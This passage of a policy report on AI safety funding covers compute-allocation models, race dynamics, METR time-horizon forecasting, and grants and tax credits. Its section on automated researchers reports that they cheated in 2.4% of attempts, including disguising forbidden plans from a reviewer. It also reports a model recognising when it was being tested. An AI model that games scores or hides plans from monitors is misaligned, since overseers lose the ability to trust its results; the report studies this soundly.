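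In this model, a government that starts late can't simply make up for the lost years by giving safety research more computing power. Gan assumes that half of a laboratory's usual progress in safety needs no dedicated computing power, since researchers learn by studying models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of the share of computing power that safety research gets. Raising that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and raising it from 5% to 100% makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

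Meeting the 57% requirement doesn't guarantee success, because the laboratory also has to develop its models. Gan therefore tests a policy he calls "learn-then-replay". For the first year the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research. Computing power doubles every six months, so by the end of that year the laboratory has four times as much. It can then repeat its original development path with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, and put the rest into safety.

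This policy keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At that level, it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. But customers get no service for 30 months, and so lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If research is between 57% and 69% as productive as Gan assumes, the model doesn't show whether a more sophisticated rule would work.

Better evidence about the productivity of safety research could reduce how much customers lose from the promises. In this scenario, if a study established that the research was as productive as Gan assumes, seven and a half months of learning would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1% of five-year value instead of 13%.

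No study has measured how fast safety research reduces danger. Gan derived his figure from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a regime of outside risk assessment would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. He treated that regime as a twelve-month pause and worked out how much safety research would have to achieve during it, which implies that a month of research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later danger. A government can therefore use the model to compare errors and policies, but not to learn how fast safety research works.

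Its results also depend on early research staying useful. If half of what researchers learn becomes obsolete as models grow more capable, learn-then-replay fails even at the productivity Gan assumes.

### Whose computing power should go to safety

If a rule gives safety research more computing power, customers or capability research must get less. In his paper on the allocation of computing power, Gan uses the same scenario to work out which of the two sources improves safety more for a given loss of customer services. One regulator oversees one laboratory, can see what every chip is doing and can enforce the rule. Before the rule, capability research gets 50% of the computing power, safety research gets 5% and customers get the remaining 45%. The danger ends when the final model is complete, and the regulator limits how much service customers may lose.

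If customers give up at most 11.5% of the services delivered during those 18 months, developers can maintain a steady safety share of just under 15%. From that point, each additional unit of safety research reduces the danger 25% more if its resources come from capability research rather than customer services, because that also delays dangerous models. But capability research then takes longer to finish, so customers wait longer for the chips it frees up.

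The best source of computing power for safety research depends on what happens to the chips used for development. If all of them can serve customers as soon as development ends, delay does more harm, and it is better to take the computing power from customers. If none of them can, delay does little harm, and capability research should give up some computing power too. The recommendation changes at a customer share of 63.5% after development ends.

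The answer also changes if laboratories spend more on research than Gan assumes. Once capability research takes more than about 64% of computing power, it becomes the cheaper source of computing power, even if customers could use every chip it frees. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power in 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Because some of that paid for safety work and internal use, the accounts suggest only that capability research may exceed 64%.

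A government can find out now how companies divide their computing power and whether chips bought for training can be used to serve customers. Both are much easier to establish than when a capability will arrive, and companies could report them if a regulator asked.

### Short races and long ones

Both of Gan's papers represent competitors only as a deadline. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model the competitors themselves in *To regulate or not*, and find that the best policy can reverse depending on how long the race is expected to last.

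In the basic model, two developers work through *W* steps towards a large prize, *B*. Each step also brings revenue, *b*. A careful developer pays a cost, *c*, at each step. A careless one pays nothing and moves *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* it has an accident and loses everything it has gained. Over time, developers copy whichever behaviour earns more.

A race is short if the prize divided by the number of steps is much larger than the revenue from each step. In the paper's example, the prize is 10,000 and the revenue per step is 4. A race of 100 steps is short because the prize is worth 100 per step. A race of a million steps is long because the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, so developers care mainly about current sales.

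In a short race, developers as a group do better by being careful if

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Two careless developers reach the prize *s* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*, so carelessness stops paying once (1 − *p*) × *s* falls below 1. An individual developer needs a stronger reason to be careful. Suppose it thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless. If it is careful, it gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. If it is careless, it gets the whole prize or half of it, which is three times as much on average, and gets it *s* times as fast. Carefulness therefore spreads only if

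*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If careless developers are one and a half times as fast as careful ones, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, every developer cuts corners even though all would do better if none did, so regulation helps. Above 78%, developers are careful without regulation, and below 33%, forcing them to be careful makes them worse off. With more than two developers, at least one is more likely to be careless and win, which raises the upper threshold and widens the range in which regulation helps.

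In a long race, developers can instead be more careful than is best for them as a group. If careful work costs 1 per step, two careful developers each net 1 per step, while two careless ones each net 2 if they aren't caught. Together they gain from carelessness as long as the risk of an accident is below one half. Yet they often stay careful at lower risks, because their rivals would respond by becoming careless too, or because they might be caught and lose that step's revenue. Han and colleagues conclude that in such cases a government should encourage risk-taking, for example by monitoring less.

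That advice depends on who an accident harms. In the basic model, it harms only the careless developer. An extension spreads the damage among the competitors, but neither version includes harm to people outside the race. Suppose each accident also does outsiders harm equal to ten times one developer's share of the prize. In the short race, carefulness is then better for everyone once the risk exceeds 3%, rather than 33%. The case for encouraging risk therefore applies to failures that harm the developers themselves, such as a product that doesn't work, but not to catastrophes that mostly harm the public.

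The length of the race still affects which penalties work. Losing one step's revenue is a serious threat to a company that depends on current sales, but it hardly matters to one that expects to win a prize worth 25 times as much per step. A government therefore needs to know whether frontier developers are competing for next year's customers or for a lead they expect to be permanent, because an occasional fine won't slow them down in the second case.

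### Whether AI can do the research

If AI will do most safety research within a few years, a government might spend less on training researchers now and save the money for computing power. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how much of this research AI can already do. Two of them work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and they built their automated researchers from the company's model Claude Opus 4.8.

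The experiment covered ten known kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving harmful answers in response to a jailbreak. For each behaviour, a team of five automated researchers read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model for up to 48 hours. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip.

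Chen and colleagues measured each behaviour with three to five benchmarks, which are standard scored tests. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. They disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They kept one benchmark for each behaviour hidden from the automated researchers to check whether the improvement was real.

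The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues then tried methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and those methods worked there too.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to design a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the behaviours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check for damage. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the people received $150 an hour.

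Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people submitted one idea and never saw how it performed, while the automated result was the best of about 150 attempts and so included some luck. In a more informative comparison, the automated researchers performed about the same across 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 that did not.

In a further test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent around 60 hours writing training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The early version ended with a score of 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. The early version had already received some safety-related training before the test, so not all of the 65% was due to the automated work.

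These results concern problems that people had already identified and built tests for. A new kind of failure would have no benchmark, so the automated researchers would have no score to improve. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, so each experiment on them would take days too. Chen and colleagues expect that safety research could then progress more slowly than capability research, which gets feedback more easily.

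The study also doesn't test research whose results people can't easily check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such work can look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI notice. A developer would then release an unsafe system believing it was safe. This could happen even if the automated researchers were honestly trying to do the work well.

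Chen and colleagues caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases the researcher resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but in some it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the monitor ran on the same model as the researchers it was checking.

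The study gives governments a reason to be careful about paying people to try many fixes against an existing test. It is also a reason to value the tests more, because someone has to notice new failures and build reliable measures of them, and in this study people chose the failures and the rules. Funding that work is useful now and would make later spending on computing power more productive.

The prospect of better research tools is a weaker reason to wait than it seems. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan calculates the best time to start a twelve-month pause in development that shifts computing power to safety. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, starting at once is still best, because early knowledge reduces the danger from every later model. If half of all early knowledge also becomes obsolete, the best time to start is about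 month nine, but waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%.

### Paying for effort or for results

Automated research and paying for results both work best where there is a reliable score. The study by Chen and colleagues also shows how such a score can mislead. When the automated researchers worked on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. If a government offered a prize for the best result on one published test, companies would probably learn to pass that test without improving on others.

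A government could design a better prize by copying the study's precautions. It could require improvement on several tests at once, keep another test secret, and refuse payment if the model had become less useful. It would also have to replace the tests regularly, since Chen and colleagues note that old ones become too easy for more capable models.

No score of this kind measures how much a piece of research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Without a good measure of results, a government can reward or require effort instead, for example by setting a minimum share of computing power for safety research. Gan shows that if a rule fixes how a laboratory divides its computing power, the regulator knows when each capability will arrive but not how dangerous it will be, since that depends on what the research achieves. A ceiling on danger would instead fix the risk but leave the regulator unsure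 how long capabilities will be delayed.

A ceiling also requires outside assessors who can estimate the danger, whereas a minimum share requires only someone who can tell what the chips are doing. Cloud providers can distinguish training a model from running it, but distinguishing safety research from capability research is much harder, and a company paid for effort has a reason to describe as much of its work as possible as safety.

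## How well can new capabilities be forecast, and how much warning does that give?

Forecasters mainly estimate when a new AI capability will arrive by extending a measured trend, asking experts, or testing a model that its developer hasn't released yet. They can use the first two methods to look years ahead. Testing a model before release gives a few weeks' notice at most, but it examines a system that already exists.

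### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend forecasters extend most often comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length means the time a skilled person needs to do the task. The model typically works several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

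For most tasks, METR first pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the work, and it averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR's staff look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form, the curve is

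*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is two hours and *β* is 1. The model then has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon is half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

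A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR measures how long tasks take by timing people who are new to the project. An employee who knows the work would often finish sooner, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to less than two hours of that employee's time.

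### Doubling times from three months to seven

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the estimate with 228 tasks instead of 170 and found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, gives another common figure, four months.

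Much of the difference comes from the choice of years. The seven-month figure includes a slower early period, while the three-month figure depends on fewer models, so a few unusual releases could change it a lot. METR uses an exponential trend because it fits the data much better than a straight line and METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. However, growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first, so a government can't tell from the data how long the current pace will last.

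The estimated doubling time holds up well against doubts about the human times behind it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, includes uncertainty that METR's method leaves out, such as that from failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less stable. If METR's human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be 2.3 times too long or too short. The analyst couldn't check whether METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too.

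A tenfold increase in the horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models and found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks which take two minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the growth in measured horizons may have come from models passing through this easier range, which they have now exceeded.

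### Why METR distrusts readings above 16 hours

When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs long tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating task length to success.

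METR is also unsure how long those tasks take people. For some, it has no reliable human times and uses experts' estimates. In March, METR (2026) calculated that correcting for errors in task length might reduce the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out no reduction at all or one as large as 60%. A measured horizon of 20 hours could therefore really be anywhere from eight to 20 hours.

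Longer tasks would raise the limit, but they are expensive to create. A 160-hour task takes a person four working weeks, and METR needs several people to finish it to get a dependable average. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new round of METR's tests in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America, these include more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones.

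### Asking the experts

Experts can allow for things that a trend leaves out, such as a chip shortage or a new law. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks specialists for forecasts that can later be checked against results. For one hard coding test, their median forecast was a score of 14%, and AI reached 33%. The comparison is rough because the forecast and the result may refer to different sets of problems.

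People who study AI full time have made similar errors. The blogger Zvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by an index of test scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI itself.

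That finding is less certain than the interval implies. Greenblatt's forecast was about AI's contribution, while the index also reflects everything else the company changed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report. The company said the material was proprietary and could have helped its competitors.

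Forecasts of when general AI will arrive have moved in both directions. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the expected dates have at times moved later, even while models were beating forecasts of their test scores. After METR's report, many forecasters moved their dates earlier. Zvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project was among them. The project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine adds that many of the premises are contested, and that most people who worry about such risks still expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

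Zvi, who shares the concern, thinks these forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because the companies had been describing the same acceleration all along. Dates that move this much after one report are a poor basis for a law that takes years to write. The forecasts are also hard to score, since people disagree about what counts as general AI.

### Testing models before release

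A test before release measures a model's capabilities instead of predicting them. In September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to find out whether it would dramatically accelerate the company's AI research. METR had access for ten business days and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR published the summary on 22 September, the day the model came out, so people who relied on it had no advance warning.

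A government can get a few weeks' notice of new capabilities if it has its own access to models, and perhaps more if it can see those a company uses only internally. METR's November report covered a model that Anthropic had finished training in July and still hadn't released four months later. Including such models also changed the estimated speed-up. Zvi notes that it was at least 1.5 times in the document Anthropic published with Opus 5.5, and about two times in METR's report six weeks later.

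Mother Jones points out that companies decide for themselves how much access to give testers such as METR. But more access wouldn't stop models from telling tests apart from real use. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* summarises OpenAI's own safety document, which says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than the previous version did.

### How test scores compare with real work

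A government can forecast test scores accurately and still misjudge what AI will do outside the test. Naam compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on test scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates implied.

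The same company's figures show much faster progress at lower success rates. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's type of curve to these four numbers gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, so it doubled roughly every five months. The same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. The calculation is crude, especially at 80%, which is well above the reported rates. But it suggests how both accounts can be right, because the agents got much better at long tasks that they still often fail and only slightly more reliable on short ones.

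Progress also varies with the kind of work. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a developer can check answers automatically and train the model on the results. For tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models see poorly. Models are also weak at judgement. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that when Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, none met the standard it expects of employees. Two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's index of capabilities.

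These gaps are less reassuring about some dangers, such as hacking, than about others. Someone who uses AI to break into a computer can see whether the attempt worked and try again if it didn't, which is close to the conditions of a test. An attacker may also accept a success rate that no employer would.

### Which way the forecasts have erred

Trend forecasts have fallen short most clearly in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, first estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. It later cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend too. Over sixteen months, task length would grow fourfold at the first rate and almost elevenfold at the second.

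Forecasts of test scores have been roughly right about the direction of progress but have underestimated its speed. The coding score was more than twice the experts' median forecast, and AISI's first estimate would have been off by a factor of nearly three after sixteen months. A government can plan around errors of that size, for instance by assuming that AI will reach a given score well before the median forecast date.

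Forecasts of what AI can do in practice have more often been too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, projected that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that such tasks are more than 100 times as long as the real tasks AI now handles reliably. But according to Zvi, the research speed-up METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the same scenario. A forecaster can evidently be too optimistic about the length of tasks AI can complete and too cautious about the pace of research, so a government shouldn't correct every AI forecast in the same direction.

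Nobody has a comparable way of forecasting when AI will cause serious harm. The date depends on who gets the model, what they want to do with it, and how well the victims have prepared. Too few large incidents have occurred to form a trend. A government can reasonably expect AI to reach a certain score on a cybersecurity test within a year or two, but it can't use that score to predict the month a hospital will lose its records.

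### From doubling time to warning time

Suppose the leading models have a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and a government wants safeguards ready before it reaches 160 hours, or about a month of a person's work. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, the warning time is

*w* = *D* × log₂(160/16).

The logarithm is about 3.3, because ten is a little more than three doublings. The three published doubling times then give these results:

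| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Warning before 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | about 10 months |
| 4 months | Newsroom America, on METR's chart | about 13 months |
| 7 months | METR, models since 2019 | about 23 months |

An error in the starting horizon matters less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon were 2.3 times as long as the measured one, the government would have about five months less warning, which is 1.2 doublings at four months each. Using a doubling time of seven months instead of four changes the forecast by ten months. If companies keep their best models internal for four months, a government that watches only public releases has nine months of warning instead of 13.

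The gap between tests and real work could add warning time. If the danger came only from AI that could complete real research tasks 80% of the time, Naam's 33-fold gap at OpenAI would mean five more doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. But counting on those months would be risky, because some harmful uses resemble the tests.

Governments often need longer than this to act. In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires audits of frontier developers, but the audits don't start until 2028, about a year and a half later. If models' time horizon doubles every four months, it grows from 16 hours to 160 in less time than that. Companies can start preparing as soon as a law passes, so some of the delay is useful. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its power to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models began in August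 2026, more than five years later. Even if the horizon doubles only every seven months, it grows more than 500-fold in that time.

Funding can move faster. In the summer of 2025, the UK announced a fund for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The fund made its first grants in February 2026. If a similar fund took seven months to set up, researchers would have about six months left at the four-month pace and 16 at the seven-month pace. That may be enough time to improve an existing safeguard, but probably not to invent a new one.

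The same formula can show when a government should have started. Suppose it needs seven months to make grants and researchers then need two and a half years, as in the example at the start of the report. To finish before models reach a horizon of 160 hours, the government would have to begin at least 37 months earlier. The horizon at that point would be about four hours if it doubles every seven months, or about 16 minutes if it doubles every four. OpenAI's o3 already had a horizon of around 110 minutes in 2025, so at the faster pace the government should have begun before o3, when AI still failed at most tasks that take a person an hour.

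A longer time horizon doesn't by itself make a model dangerous. A model that can do a month's programming may be used for harmless work such as payroll software, and METR's figure doesn't measure whether the model will follow instructions or who is allowed to use it. Some dangers also don't require a long horizon. The models whose developers couldn't rule out a biological-weapons risk in 2025 had horizons of a few hours at most, so a government that tracked only task length would have had no warning of that risk.

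## Which incentives reward companies for doing safety research?

Governments can pay for research in advance, which economists call push funding, or pay only if someone produces a result, which they call pull funding. Grants, tax credits and subsidised computing power are push funding, because researchers keep the money even if they find nothing useful. Pull funding includes prizes and advance purchase commitments.

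| Incentive | What the government must know beforehand | Who loses if the research fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Which questions and researchers deserve money | The government |
| Tax credit | What counts as safety research | The government and the company, in proportion to what each paid |
| Prize | How to recognise a success | Everyone who competed |
| Advance purchase commitment | What the product must do, and how much of it to buy | The company |
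| Subsidised computing power | Whether a lack of chips is holding the research back | The government loses the chips' time, the researchers their own |

A company can sometimes collect the money without doing more for safety, either because it had already planned the research or because it relabels capability research as safety research. How easily it can do this depends on the details of each scheme.

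### Grants and the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that began with just over £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By the time it announced the grants in February 2026, the fund had grown to over £27 million, or about £450,000 a project. The recipients were in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

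To award a grant, a government has to judge proposals, but it doesn't have to know what a solution will look like. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first sent a short account of the problem and their plan. Those who passed worked with an assigned expert for four weeks to improve their proposals, which a panel that excluded this expert then assessed. The funded projects include one that tries to make the outcome of AI training more predictable and another that uses the economics of incentives to study how to control AI systems, and it would be hard to write prize rules for either.

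If a project fails, the fund loses what it has spent so far. AISI limits this loss by paying monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones.

Companies may apply too, and could request grants for work they were going to do anyway. The UK AI Security Institute also runs a smaller Challenge Fund for universities and nonprofits, and asks them for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants can easily promise that, but the promise is more believable from a university group that can't afford computing time than from a company with billions of dollars to spend.

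Frontier developers take part in the Alignment Project mostly as donors. Anthropic supported the fund from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. Joint funding can help with spillovers, because companies share the cost of research they all want to use. But the research may show that the donors' own products are unsafe.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money doesn't influence selection and only lets the fund accept more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. But the guidance for the same round allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. Both can be true because OpenAI joined late, but under this rule a donor that joined earlier could influence which questions get funded.

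Some of the fund's advisers have ties to donors or recipients. Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, which received one of the grants. These ties are hard to avoid in such a small field, and they aren't evidence of a biased decision. AISI could reassure outsiders by publishing the funders' scores. The fund could also help by visibly paying for work that companies have reasons to avoid, such as building small models that misbehave.

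The fund's size and continuity may matter more than its independence. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, £27 million is about $36 million, less than 1% of the $5 billion or more that OpenAI reportedly spent on research and development in 2024. The government had promised a second round for summer 2026, but by August the fund's website, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, described a similar programme that year as unlikely, though the institute expected other academic grants. Researchers who might change fields for this work need to know that funding will last beyond one round.

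### A 25% tax credit for safety research

A tax credit lets the company choose its own projects. The US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed one in early 2025. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group was pressing Republicans to include it in their budget bill. Congress passed the bill that July without the credit.

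Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a tax credit worth 25% of qualifying investment. A company would have to spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before and publish its findings, although it could redact them for security. It would also have to maintain a public safety policy that covers, among other things, risk assessment and incident response. The credit would expire after ten years, which would give companies time to plan and make Congress review the results.

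The proposal doesn't make clear how much a company would receive. Suppose a company raises its qualifying spending from $100 million one year to $140 million the next. If the credit covers all qualifying spending once it exceeds the previous year's total, the credit is worth 25% of $140 million, or $35 million. If it covers only the increase, it is worth 25% of $40 million, or $10 million.

ARI's own explanation doesn't make clear which reading is right. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel describes a company with $40 million of qualifying investment and applies the 25% to all of it, which fits the first reading. But he then treats the resulting $10 million as income on which the company owes no tax. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, that would save the company only $2.1 million, or about five cents per dollar of research.

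On the first reading, the government would pay mainly for existing research. In the example, $25 million of the $35 million rewards the $100 million that the company was already spending. If the company spent $101 million instead of $140 million, it would still receive $25.25 million while adding only $1 million of new research. It would have little reason to do more, because it has to exceed this year's spending to be rewarded next year. If it spent $140 million this year and $139 million next year, it would get nothing for the second year.

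The second reading avoids that waste but leaves companies with almost no incentive. If a company spends one more dollar this year, its credit rises by 25 cents. That dollar also raises the baseline for next year, so next year's credit falls by 25 cents. If *c* is the rate of the credit and *i* the company's discount rate, the extra dollar is worth

*c* − *c*/(1 + *i*).

At a discount rate of 10%, losing 25 cents next year is like losing 22.7 cents today. A company whose spending keeps rising therefore gains about 2 cents from the extra dollar instead of 25. In the example, a company that raises its annual research spending from $100 million to $140 million and keeps it there gets $10 million once, while spending an extra $40 million every year.

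The second reading also rewards irregular spending. A company that alternates between spending $100 million and $140 million a year collects $10 million every other year, while one that spends a steady $120 million gets nothing. Companies could create some of this variation by changing when they buy equipment or pay contractors.

A research tax credit gives companies little reason to spend more if that spending raises the baseline for their later credits. The US Congress made this mistake in 1981, when it created a 25% credit for research spending above a company's average over the previous three years. An extra dollar earned 25 cents, but it also raised the baseline by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years, which reduced later credits. At a 10% discount rate, the net gain was about 4 cents. Congress replaced the moving baseline in 1989.

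For safety research, Congress could fix the baseline at what each company spent before the law was announced. Every dollar above it would then earn the full 25 cents. But the industry is growing so fast that the government would soon be paying for increases that would have happened anyway. Congress could instead define the baseline as a share of each company's total research spending, so that a company would earn the credit only by devoting a larger share of that spending to safety.

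### What counts as safety research

ARI lists eight qualifying areas. Some, such as alignment, are close to what most people mean by AI safety. Others are broader, including data privacy, protection against unauthorised access, and effective interaction between people and AI. Companies already have commercial reasons to work on these broader areas, such as keeping criminals out of their computers and making chatbots pleasant to use. A company could also raise its qualifying spending from $100 million to $140 million without starting any new projects, by counting $40 million of existing work that fits one of the eight areas.

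Companies have responded to tax breaks for research by relabelling other expenses as research. China cut taxes for firms whose research spending exceeded a set share of their sales. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of the research spending that firms reported. Relabelling would probably be harder to police in safety research, because even researchers disagree about whether work on human feedback counts as safety research.

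The requirement to publish helps because it lets outsiders see what the money paid for. It also directs the credit towards research with spillovers, which companies have the least reason to fund themselves. But a company with a valuable finding may decide that secrecy is worth more than 25 cents on the dollar, or redact the useful part and claim the credit anyway. The required safety policy would change less because, as Haykel notes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such policies when ARI made its proposal.

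A company that makes a loss owes no corporate income tax, so an ordinary tax credit gives it nothing that year. Haykel suggests that the government could pay such companies in cash or let them sell their credits. Otherwise, the credit would favour the most profitable developers over those that depend on investors' money.

*How Does Corporate Tax Policy Influence Innovation?* (Mulligan, Baid and Lakdawalla, 2025) reviews the evidence on tax incentives for research in general and reports that they increase research spending but appear to have much more limited effects on innovation. If a tax credit for safety research followed the same pattern, it would look successful in the tax statistics but add fewer safeguards than the spending suggests.

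### Credits for buyers, patents and medals

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a broader tax scheme for the United States, with both a credit for safety research and incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. The government would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. The 2025 draft also included escalating tax penalties, which the published article's abstract no longer lists separately.

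The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed the draft, lists work that would qualify, including alignment research, testing against attackers, methods for explaining a model's decisions, and training staff to design secure systems. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel accept that nobody can yet measure safety well, and want to start with broad categories that an auditor can verify, then refine those categories later. ARI's narrower proposal has firmer conditions on publication and past spending, but under it a company keeps its credit even if its model later causes a disaster. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would make the company pay the money back.

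The model for these incentives is the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a tax credit for testing drugs for rare diseases. Writing in AI Frontiers, Arbel points out that drug companies already had plenty of money, as the leading AI developers do now. The credit changed how they spent it. Hundreds of drugs for rare diseases won approval in the following decades. But the act also gave each successful drug seven years without direct competition, so the approvals can't all be attributed to the tax credit. Regulators could also check whether a drug worked before a company sold it, while AI safety research still lacks a comparable test.

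Arbel calls his wider programme "catalytic regulation", meaning rewards that steer companies towards safety without orders or fines. He thinks it is more realistic in the United States than mandatory rules, and expects it to produce the methods and tests that later rules would need.

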